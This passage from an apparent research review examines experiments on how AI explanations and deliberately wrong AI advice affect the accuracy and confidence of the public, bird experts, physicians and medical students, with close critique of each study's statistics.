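### The general public and skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. The members of the public first read a tutorial on how to recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, a common mole. An AI system diagnosed every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that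 each person received ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones.

One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups also got an explanation: a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The AI that made the diagnoses could not produce text, so the researchers gave each diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and told it to explain the reasons. GPT-4V also explained wrong diagnoses, so its texts are post-hoc explanations like those DeepSeek V3 wrote for Palod and colleagues.

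Participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
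| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. The first two columns therefore show changes in agreement with right and wrong diagnoses. Adding a written explanation to the diagnosis raised agreement by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanation made people more willing to follow the AI but did not help them tell when it was right.

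The written explanations still have the best result in the last column because the AI was right 83% of the time. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, the written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points and the bare diagnosis by 3.0. The written explanations beat the bare diagnosis only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

The evidence that written explanations differ in effect from other kinds is weaker than it appears in the table. Neither the 4.8-point nor the 6.5-point difference is statistically significant, and their sum, 11.3 points, is only just significant (*p* = .032, 95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). Xu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the written explanations and the heatmaps or similar photographs, whether the AI was right or wrong.

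Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy rose about 11 points more with written explanations than with heatmaps and about 9 points more than with similar photographs. Both differences are significant, although the paper's main text gives smaller *p*-values than its supplement. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy more than heatmaps did only if the dermatologists had rated the explanations highly, and the difference was then 12 points (*p* = .033). Novices may find a wrong diagnosis hardest to reject when the AI describes it well.

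In one case, the AI mistook an unusual-looking mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could see some in the mole and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

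When the AI was wrong, confidence was also a worse guide to accuracy among people who had read a written explanation than among those who hadn't (*p* < .001). Average confidence, however, rose by 1.9 points both with written explanations and with the bare diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model's fluent, authoritative prose makes its reasoning feel plausible. But they had told GPT-4V to be as brief as possible, use bullet points and list only criteria it was certain of. As they acknowledge, the explanations were therefore short and probably sounded confident. Length is unlikely to have caused the effect they found. Tone may have, but so may content, because the text, unlike a heatmap, named the same signs as the tutorial.

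### Physicians with a harder task

The physicians had an average of six years' experience. They also saw 12 photographs but had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each. The main analysis covered four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The types of explanation ranked in almost the reverse of their order among the public.

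| What physicians saw | Change in accuracy of first diagnosis | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +1.8 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +2.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +2.4 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +3.5 |

Physicians gained the least accuracy and the most confidence with written explanations. The differences from the bare diagnosis could be due to chance on both measures, but they don't suggest that the text helped physicians judge the AI's answers.

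When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points with any kind of output, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

The accuracy figures don't support this conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy was already low before they saw the AI's suggestions. Suppose a physician first diagnoses a case of Lyme disease as psoriasis, then switches to atopic dermatitis because the AI wrongly suggests it. The physician has accepted a wrong answer, but the score stays at zero. If the physicians were about as accurate on these photographs as on the rest, this could have happened in almost nine cases out of ten without affecting the results. In the public's task, anyone who switched to a wrong diagnosis gave up a right one, so every such switch lowered the score.

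Xu and colleagues also counted how many participants were "deferential", meaning that they were right on some photographs when the AI was right but on none when it was wrong. This measure has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of being wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. For a member of the public with 70% accuracy, the chance would be about 9%. Deferential participants in both groups had been less accurate than the others before they saw the AI, but the definition alone would produce some of that difference.

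To compare people with different amounts of training on the same task, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same photographs that the physicians had seen. The students were more likely than the physicians to be deferential, by 6.7 percentage points (*p* = .037). Among students and physicians together, those who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be deferential, by 7.3 points (*p* = .005). Both results suggest that knowledge protects people from deferring to the AI, and comparing students with physicians is fairer than comparing physicians with the public. But people who know less also miss more cases on their own, so some of the gap could appear even if everyone trusted the AI equally.

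One result does suggest that the physicians read the text differently from the public. Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely with written explanations (correlation 0.494) than without AI (0.084), and this held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues think caution about language models made the physicians think harder. The correlation of 0.494 has a *p*-value of .010, which implies only about 26 physicians, so the result needs repeating. The physicians' regression tables also include a category for people under 18, so at least one participant must have given a wrong age or wasn't a physician.

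### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's output. In the human-first order, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's output and then answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the output before answering, and the researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider.

According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong, but the paper's results are weaker than that. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for the public (*p* = .650) or the physicians (*p* = .572). The evidence for harm comes from the share of deferential participants. Among the public, this share averaged 8.4 points higher in the AI-first order, but the increase was not significant for any kind of output. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with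 written explanations.

The similar final accuracy doesn't rule out harm either. Members of the public saw only two wrong diagnoses, so a 10-point drop in accuracy on those photographs would lower their overall accuracy by 1.7 points, which is within the study's margin of error. The human-first and AI-first groups also gave their final answers under different conditions, since only the human-first group could see the AI's output at that point.

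*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The new abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of participants and the same contrast between the public and physicians. But it fits the results better, because it says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people may stay too close to the first answer they see.

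The new abstract still describes the physicians as benefiting whether or not the AI was right, although the preprint found no clear change in their accuracy when the AI was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the published findings suggest making users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's as a remedy. This is a reasonable precaution, but the study did not show that it improves final accuracy.

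### Bird experts and weaker birders

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave experts and non-experts the same task. They recruited 136 people, mostly through birding and conservation groups and a filtered online panel, and tested them on six birds. A clustering algorithm sorted them by score into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. A test like this measures expertise better than a job title or self-rating does. But the researchers tried to recruit only people with some knowledge of birds, so the non-experts were weak birders rather than complete novices.

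Each person identified 12 birds from photographs, saw the AI's identification with an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right on six birds and wrong on six. Some participants read a one-sentence description of features such as a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data.

The explanations could also be right or wrong, independently of the identification. A right explanation matched the species the AI named, even if that species was wrong. A wrong description contained a factual error, such as giving a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. A wrong set of photographs included at least two birds of other species. Everyone saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong identification and right or wrong explanation.

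Morrison and colleagues used two measures of reliance:

switching to right advice = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

resisting wrong advice = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong.

If someone starts out wrong on four of the six birds that the AI gets right, and changes three of those answers to match the AI, they score 75% for switching. If they also start out right on two of the six birds that the AI gets wrong, and keep one of those answers, they score 50% for resisting. The other four birds that the AI gets wrong don't count towards either measure, because the person was wrong from the start. Swapping one wrong answer for another on those birds therefore doesn't lower either score, as in the physicians' task.

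| Group | Explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Description | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts | Photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts | Description | 48% | 57% |
| Experts | Photographs | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone scored 50%. The experts did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The non-experts did slightly worse with the AI than they would have by copying all its answers.

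Experts resisted wrong advice significantly more often than non-experts did, with both kinds of explanation. The direction is plausible, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because the non-experts gave so few right first answers. Judging by the percentages in the table, the 28 non-experts who read descriptions gave 21 in total, and the 25 who saw photographs gave 25. If about half of these were for birds that the AI got wrong, the non-experts' resistance scores are based on 10 to 13 answers for each kind of explanation.

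Some of the statistical models gave unreliable estimates because there were so few answers. For descriptions, the model that allowed the effect of a right or wrong explanation to depend on expertise produced enormous coefficients with *p*-values of .98. This usually happens when everyone in one condition responds the same way, and the non-experts may never have kept a right answer in one condition. The difference between experts and non-experts became significant only after the researchers simplified the model.

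### When experts gave up right answers

Even bird experts could be misled by a convincing explanation. When the AI named the wrong species and its three photographs didn't match that species, experts who had identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time. They kept it only 29% of the time when all three photographs did match, which made the wrong answer look better supported.

Consistency isn't quite a surface cue, because photographs of the named species help a viewer understand what the AI is claiming, and an expert can compare them with the bird in question. But consistent photographs don't show that the AI chose the right species. In Chaiken and Ledgerwood's terms, the evidence may have been ambiguous enough for an impression of coherence to bias how the experts read it. Descriptions had no such effect, as experts' resistance did not differ significantly between right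 and wrong ones (*p* = .41).

The non-experts also responded to photographs, but mainly when the AI was right. They switched to its right answer 26 points more often when the photographs matched its identification than when they did not (*p* = .01). The difference between right and wrong descriptions was only 3 points (*p* = .68). People can see that three photographs show three different species without knowing anything about birds, but they may need some knowledge to notice that a description of a warbler is false. Novices may therefore be able to judge an explanation by its consistency even when they can't check its facts, as they could with some of ChatGPT's self-contradictory answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

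Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, extended this work to cognitive style, meaning whether people prefer to take in information as words or as images. They found that cognitive style affected people's decisions and that the effect depended on the kind of explanation. The study has the same task and number of participants as the earlier one, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data and not independent confirmation. If style matters, researchers comparing experts and novices should check whether one group contains more people who prefer text.

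### Assertive and tentative wording

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of each explanation. Assertive explanations included words such as "definitely" and "clearly", tentative ones used "might be" or "appears to be", and neutral ones had no such words. Each participant saw four explanations in each tone, and the tone was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

Tone had no detectable effect on whether people switched to right advice (*p* = .77 for descriptions and .79 for photographs) or resisted wrong advice (*p* = .58 and .86). It also did not detectably change the effect of a right or wrong explanation. The researchers conclude that tone did not affect people's decisions, but the study was too small to rule out effects that would matter in practice.

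When wrong advice came with a faulty description, the published resistance coefficient for assertive compared with neutral wording was −0.31 (*p* = .58). If this is a change in log odds, as seems likely from the model, assertive wording multiplied the odds that people kept a right answer by about 0.73, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.24 to 2.2. Assertive wording could therefore have made people much more or much less likely to give up a right answer.

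Tone also had little room to affect either group's decisions. Non-experts accepted the AI's answer almost every time, so assertive wording could hardly make them accept it more often. Tentative wording could have lowered acceptance, but non-experts had no good alternative answer. Experts often had their own answer, and a small change in their belief would show up only if it was enough to make them change that answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for the probability that an answer was right, which can register much smaller changes.

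The change in wording was also mild, adding a word or two to a single sentence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' explanations stated outright whether the model was sure. And because every participant saw all three tones from an AI that was wrong half the time, some may have learned to ignore tone. One complained that assertive explanations had come with wrong identifications. We would expect this from experts if catching mistakes teaches them to distrust a confident tone, but the study did not test whether tone mattered more on the first few birds than on the last few.

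Morrison and colleagues asked participants which tone they would prefer, and 31 of the 136 wanted it to match the AI's confidence in each answer. Others liked assertive wording because it was comforting, and one said it would make them "feel more secure about the answer". That comfort is a risk if the AI sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

Francisco Calisto and others reached a different conclusion about tone in an earlier study, from 2023, which Morrison and colleagues describe. Radiologists with different amounts of experience classified mammograms with the help of assertive or tentative explanations, and Calisto's team concluded that the best tone depends on the reader's expertise. But they did not record the radiologists' own answers first, so they could not measure how often the radiologists switched answers or resisted the AI's advice. Everyone in the study also had medical training.

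### Knowledge and the other differences between groups

The physicians and the public in the skin study read different explanations, although MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The two groups also saw different photographs and answered different kinds of questions, and the researchers told GPT-4V to write for a layperson in one case and a medical reader in the other.

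Even with identical explanations, physicians would differ from the public in more than knowledge. They are used to taking responsibility for a diagnosis and weighing a colleague's opinion against their own. Either habit could make them more cautious about an AI's answer in a field they know nothing about. The medical students share some of this background, so they are a better comparison group, but they have less practice as well as less knowledge. Bird experts may likewise care more than others about identifying a bird correctly. Researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from these other differences by testing the same people inside and outside their field, for example by giving both physicians and birders questions about skin and birds.

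Resisting wrong advice also doesn't show that experts discount length or tone, because an expert who recognizes a Magnolia Warbler can reject the AI's wrong answer without considering how the explanation reads. To find out whether experts discount tone, researchers need to include questions that the experts can't settle by checking, as the log-odds model showed.

A direct test would show experts and novices the same right and wrong answers, with explanations that make the same claims at different lengths and in different tones. It would also need to be large. Suppose that confident wording raises acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points among novices and by 5 among experts, and that the researchers want to detect the 10-point difference between these effects. If acceptance is near 50% and each combination of group and tone has *n* judgments, the standard error of that difference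 is about 1/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level requires the difference to be 2.8 standard errors, so

2.8/√*n* = 0.10, which gives *n* = 784.

With two groups and two tones, that comes to 3,136 judgments of wrong answers, if each judgment is independent. The same judgments could also test length if half the explanations in each combination of group and tone were long and half were short. Participants in Morrison and colleagues' study judged 816 wrong identifications, spread over three tones and two kinds of explanation.

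## Trials in which clinicians and medical students received wrong AI advice

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment solved so few of the skin cases on their own that their scores could hardly show whether the AI's errors misled them. Other researchers have used cases that doctors can often solve, and some have deliberately added errors to the AI advice.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations

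*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

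Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

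These averages include the three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Reading the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the errors may have been even larger. The training clearly didn't fully protect physicians from the errors, but all of them had received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

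### Which control group would settle the matter

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that inaccurate information has this effect whatever its source. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistake in a colleague's referral letter.

The trial can't show whether the physicians were less critical of the advice because it came from an AI or would have accepted the same errors from any source, since ChatGPT was the source in both groups. Researchers would need a control group that receives the same errors in the same words but believes they come from a colleague or a textbook. If that group did equally badly, there would be no reason to blame automation. If it did better, the physicians must have been less critical of the AI.

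The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point gap combines any harm from the wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that correct ones would have given. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial in Pakistan, had such a group. Its physicians scored 42.6% with ordinary resources alone and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. By the calculation above, the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored about 57% on the cases with planted errors, which is still higher than 42.6%.

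That comparison is weak, since the cases and the physicians may have differed. Even the groups with unaltered AI advice scored 13.5 points apart in the two trials. But a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis may still have contained useful evidence and sensible next steps, which earned the physicians marks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes better evidence of harm, from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below what they achieved without AI.

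Physicians can also trust a model too little. In the trial with the unaided group, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have missed or rejected some of its good advice. Making physicians more skeptical of everything the model writes could worsen this problem.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, concerns a more selective remedy for 72 physicians. The remedy is a behavioral nudge, which changes how information appears but leaves people free to decide. It gives physicians a figure for the model's baseline accuracy and a color-coded signal of confidence in each case. Like a general warning, the baseline figure is the same for every case, so only the colors could help physicians tell good advice from bad. Because physicians receive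 the figure and the colors together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether a general warning affects how medical students use diagnostic advice. The warning made no meaningful difference, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, perhaps because the students already gave advice labeled as ChatGPT's less weight than people usually give to advice.

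### Errors that came without an explanation

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it comes without a written explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast images, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

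| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 points |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions wrong. This study also had no condition without advice. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but those suggestions probably hid some of the difference in their skill.

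*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's mistake if they saw the results of their own decisions. In the first experiment, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labeled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

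Most doctors gave the drug more often to the patients labeled highly sensitive, and afterwards judged it more effective for them. The doctors' choices may have made the label look right. Suppose a doctor treats 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 patients in the first group recover and 13.5 in the second. The doctor sees more recoveries where the AI predicted them, even though treated patients recover at the same rate in both groups. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not notice.

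The disease was invented, so the doctors could not use medical knowledge to check the labels and were novices on this question. The experiment shows that medical training alone did not teach them to test an AI's claims against outcomes, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a disease they knew.

### A model of how explanations add weight

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations directly in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. In their study, 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years made 3,855 paid decisions. Each student saw 15 cases with five possible drugs, one of them correct, and divided 100 percentage points among the drugs before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. The AI was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. The students had averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test.

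The payment rewarded students for reporting their probabilities honestly. For each set of probabilities, they earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences from the truth. A student earned 2 yuan for putting everything on the correct drug, nothing for putting everything on a wrong one, and 1.20 yuan for spreading the points evenly. An unsure student would therefore lose money on average by pretending to be certain.

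Half of the students also saw an explanation. For a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack, for example, GPT-4o compared his blood fats with recommended levels and argued that a statin should take priority over a drug for his high triglycerides. Such explanations contain medical reasons as well as polished prose.

Khanna and colleagues model the effect as a weight that inflates the student's belief in whatever the AI recommends. Let *p* be the student's initial belief in that drug and *μ* the AI's accuracy. Let *q* be how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and *λ* how susceptible the student is to explanations. The weight is *W* = exp(*λq*), and if the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, then

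belief after the advice = *pμW* / [*pμW* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4].

Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being right, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it. Without an explanation, *W* is 1 and the student's belief should rise to 0.219/(0.219 + 0.047), or 82%. If the AI adds an explanation with a *q* of 0.8 and the student's *λ* is 0.87, *W* is about 2 and belief rises to 90%, whether or not the drug is right. The explanation adds *λq*, about 0.69, to the log-odds, just as the surface cue added 1.10 in the earlier model.

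Khanna and colleagues also worked backwards from the students' beliefs to calculate how accurate a perfect reasoner would have had to think the AI was to reach them. (In their example, they write that moving from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 85%, but their formula gives 77%.) The table shows this implied accuracy with two other measures.

| | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
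|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct drug | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy implied by the change in belief | 83.9% | 88.2% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Average shift towards the AI's drug | 34.7 points | 37.0 points | 47.8 points | 55.5 points |

The AI was 73% accurate, but students who saw its explanations changed their beliefs as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call both figures over-reliance, but only the second is evidence of over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers, because a student who recognizes good advice should trust it more than the AI's average accuracy warrants.

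Much of the excess trust was present even without explanations. The implied accuracy was already 83.9% for right advice and 75.8% for wrong advice, although the model predicts 73% for both. When the averages are converted to odds, explanations multiplied the students' trust by about 1.4 when the AI was right and 1.2 when it was wrong, well below the factor of 2 in the example.

### Whether explanations made students worse at spotting errors

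Explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, the average gain is 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations also impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad, but the implied accuracy, which takes initial beliefs into account, shows no such impairment. On that measure, the gap between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. Khanna and colleagues relied instead on the size of students' changes in belief, which explanations increased more for wrong advice than for right advice. But students' beliefs can change more when the AI is wrong, because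 students are less likely to agree with it already, and they changed more after wrong advice even without explanations.

Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that explanations are equally good, on average, for right and wrong recommendations, because a language model writes its explanation without access to the correct answer. However, a language model might write worse explanations for the cases it gets wrong, as ChatGPT did when it contradicted itself on some of Kim and colleagues' questions. A student who noticed such a flaw would be right to give the explanation less weight.

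The experiment also tested a way of expressing doubt by showing some students one recommended drug and others the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points with the single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the probabilities made explanations more harmful, but given their standard errors, the difference between these effects could be anywhere from about −3 to 10 points. Students who saw an explanation with probabilities still gave the correct drug 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for those who saw one with a single recommendation. Showing the probabilities seems to have helped students a little when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its second choice was sometimes right.

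### The students with the most to lose

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy most among students who had started with the right answer. They gave the correct drug 35.7% of the time after advice without an explanation and 21.3% of the time after advice with one. Among students who had started with a wrong answer, accuracy fell only from 4.9% to 3.6% because it was already close to zero. When the AI was right, the gain was among students who had started with a wrong answer, whose accuracy rose by 13.9 points.

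The same limit makes it harder to compare stronger and weaker students. The table divides the students into quarters by the accuracy of their initial answers and shows the probability they gave to the correct drug when the AI was wrong. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Initial accuracy | No explanation | Explanation | Change | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 9.2% | 6.6% | −2.6 points | 28% |
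| Second quarter | 11.5% | 6.9% | −4.6 points | 40% |
| Third quarter | 13.3% | 8.1% | −5.2 points | 39% |
| Highest quarter | 25.5% | 15.5% | −10.0 points | 39% |

The top quarter of students lost the most points when given a misleading explanation, but they also started with the highest scores. They lost about the same proportion of their starting score as the two middle quarters did, and they still scored higher with a misleading explanation than any other quarter did without one.

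Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations hurt competent but unsure students most. These students lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained 3.6 when it was right. But the regression testing whether competence changes the effect of a misleading explanation gives an estimate of −9.3 points with a standard error of 6.3, so the apparent difference could easily be due to chance.

This matters because they propose showing explanations only to less competent users. They report that explanations caused a net loss of 2.0 points for the highest quarter. Yet the effects they publish for this quarter are a gain of 4.2 points when the AI is right and a loss of 10.0 when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, that is a net gain of about 0.4 points. The case for hiding explanations from good students is therefore weak.

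### Novices who followed misleading explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 students at an earlier stage, who had finished their foundational courses but hadn't begun major clinical rotations. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a correct AI explanation, a misleading one or none. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from true premises, like the cart explanation. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*.

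| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Without explanations, the students appear to have been guessing. Random guesses on five-option questions would be right 20% of the time, and each wrong option would receive a quarter of the wrong guesses. The students were therefore close to complete novices on this test, despite their years of study.

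Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, as we would expect if students responded to having an explanation rather than to its quality. The effect on their answers is harder to explain. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that students given misleading explanations chose the wrong option those explanations promoted about 64% of the time, compared with 20% for students given no explanation. If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, students who read them should have been right far more often than 23% of the time.

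Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation did more harm than correct guidance did good. But the students couldn't check either kind, so it is not clear why they would follow one and ignore the other. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more plainly to a particular option. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that students given ready-made answers may learn less from them. That could explain a poor result on a later test, but not why the same kind of student followed misleading explanations so readily. Other trials need to replicate the asymmetry before anyone relies on it.

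Students have gained from AI help in other settings. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. They must have corrected some of the model's mistakes to beat it, so they presumably knew more about their cases than Teng and colleagues' students did about theirs.

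### Is partial knowledge the most exposed position?

Someone who knows a little medicine might be easier to mislead than a complete novice. They can follow a technical argument and recognize the true parts, but may be unable to find the false step. They also start with more correct answers that they could be talked out of. In the earlier log-odds model, the expert with a slight doubt moved a little further than the novice for similar reasons.

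The trials don't establish that people with moderate knowledge are the most vulnerable to wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues provide the best test, because their radiologists had three levels of experience and read the same kind of image with the same kind of advice. The least experienced did worst when the suggestions were wrong, and the moderately experienced did only slightly better, so there is no sign that the middle group was the most vulnerable. Still, even an inexperienced radiologist knows far more than a member of the public, and the advice contained no argument that a half-informed reader might find convincing.

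The medical students are harder to compare with one another. Teng and colleagues' novices got only 21% right by guessing, so their accuracy could fall by at most 21 points. A better measure is the increase in the share of students choosing the AI's wrong answer, which was about 44 points for the novices and 55.5 points for the more advanced students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. The larger increase fits the idea that partial knowledge is dangerous, but the more advanced students also had a good reason to follow the AI, because they knew it was right more than 70% of the time.

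Practicing physicians can't be placed on the same scale, because Qazi and colleagues scored them on a marking scheme and compared wrong advice with right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites other research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did. The evidence suggests that people with more knowledge are usually less likely to be misled, but it is too limited to show whether people with intermediate knowledge are most at risk.

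Training people to look for errors may not replace that knowledge. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students taught to evaluate language models identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy.

### Wrong content and persuasive form

A physician who follows a wrong diagnosis may be responding to the claim, the reasons given for it or how well the text reads. Most of these trials varied only whether the content was right. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and both groups read ChatGPT's prose. Teng and colleagues kept their correct and misleading explanations similar in length and format, so neither can explain the difference between the two groups. The radiologists and the doctors in the experiment with the invented disease saw only a category or a label. The review *Augmentation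 or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Khanna and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of length, fluency and tone, and it gives a rough upper limit on that effect. When the AI was wrong, advice without an explanation moved students 47.8 points towards the wrong drug, and advice with an explanation moved them 55.5. Unexplained advice therefore produced about six-sevenths of the shift seen with explained advice. The remaining 7.7 points include the effect of the medical reasons given, so length, fluency and tone probably accounted for only a small part of the harm in this experiment. They could matter more where people are less willing to follow a recommendation without an explanation.

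Explanations can also help clinicians reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Researchers have to vary the explanation itself to find out how much its form matters, as in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, where radiologists received explanations in different formats.

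## What model outputs and rater preferences show outside controlled experiments

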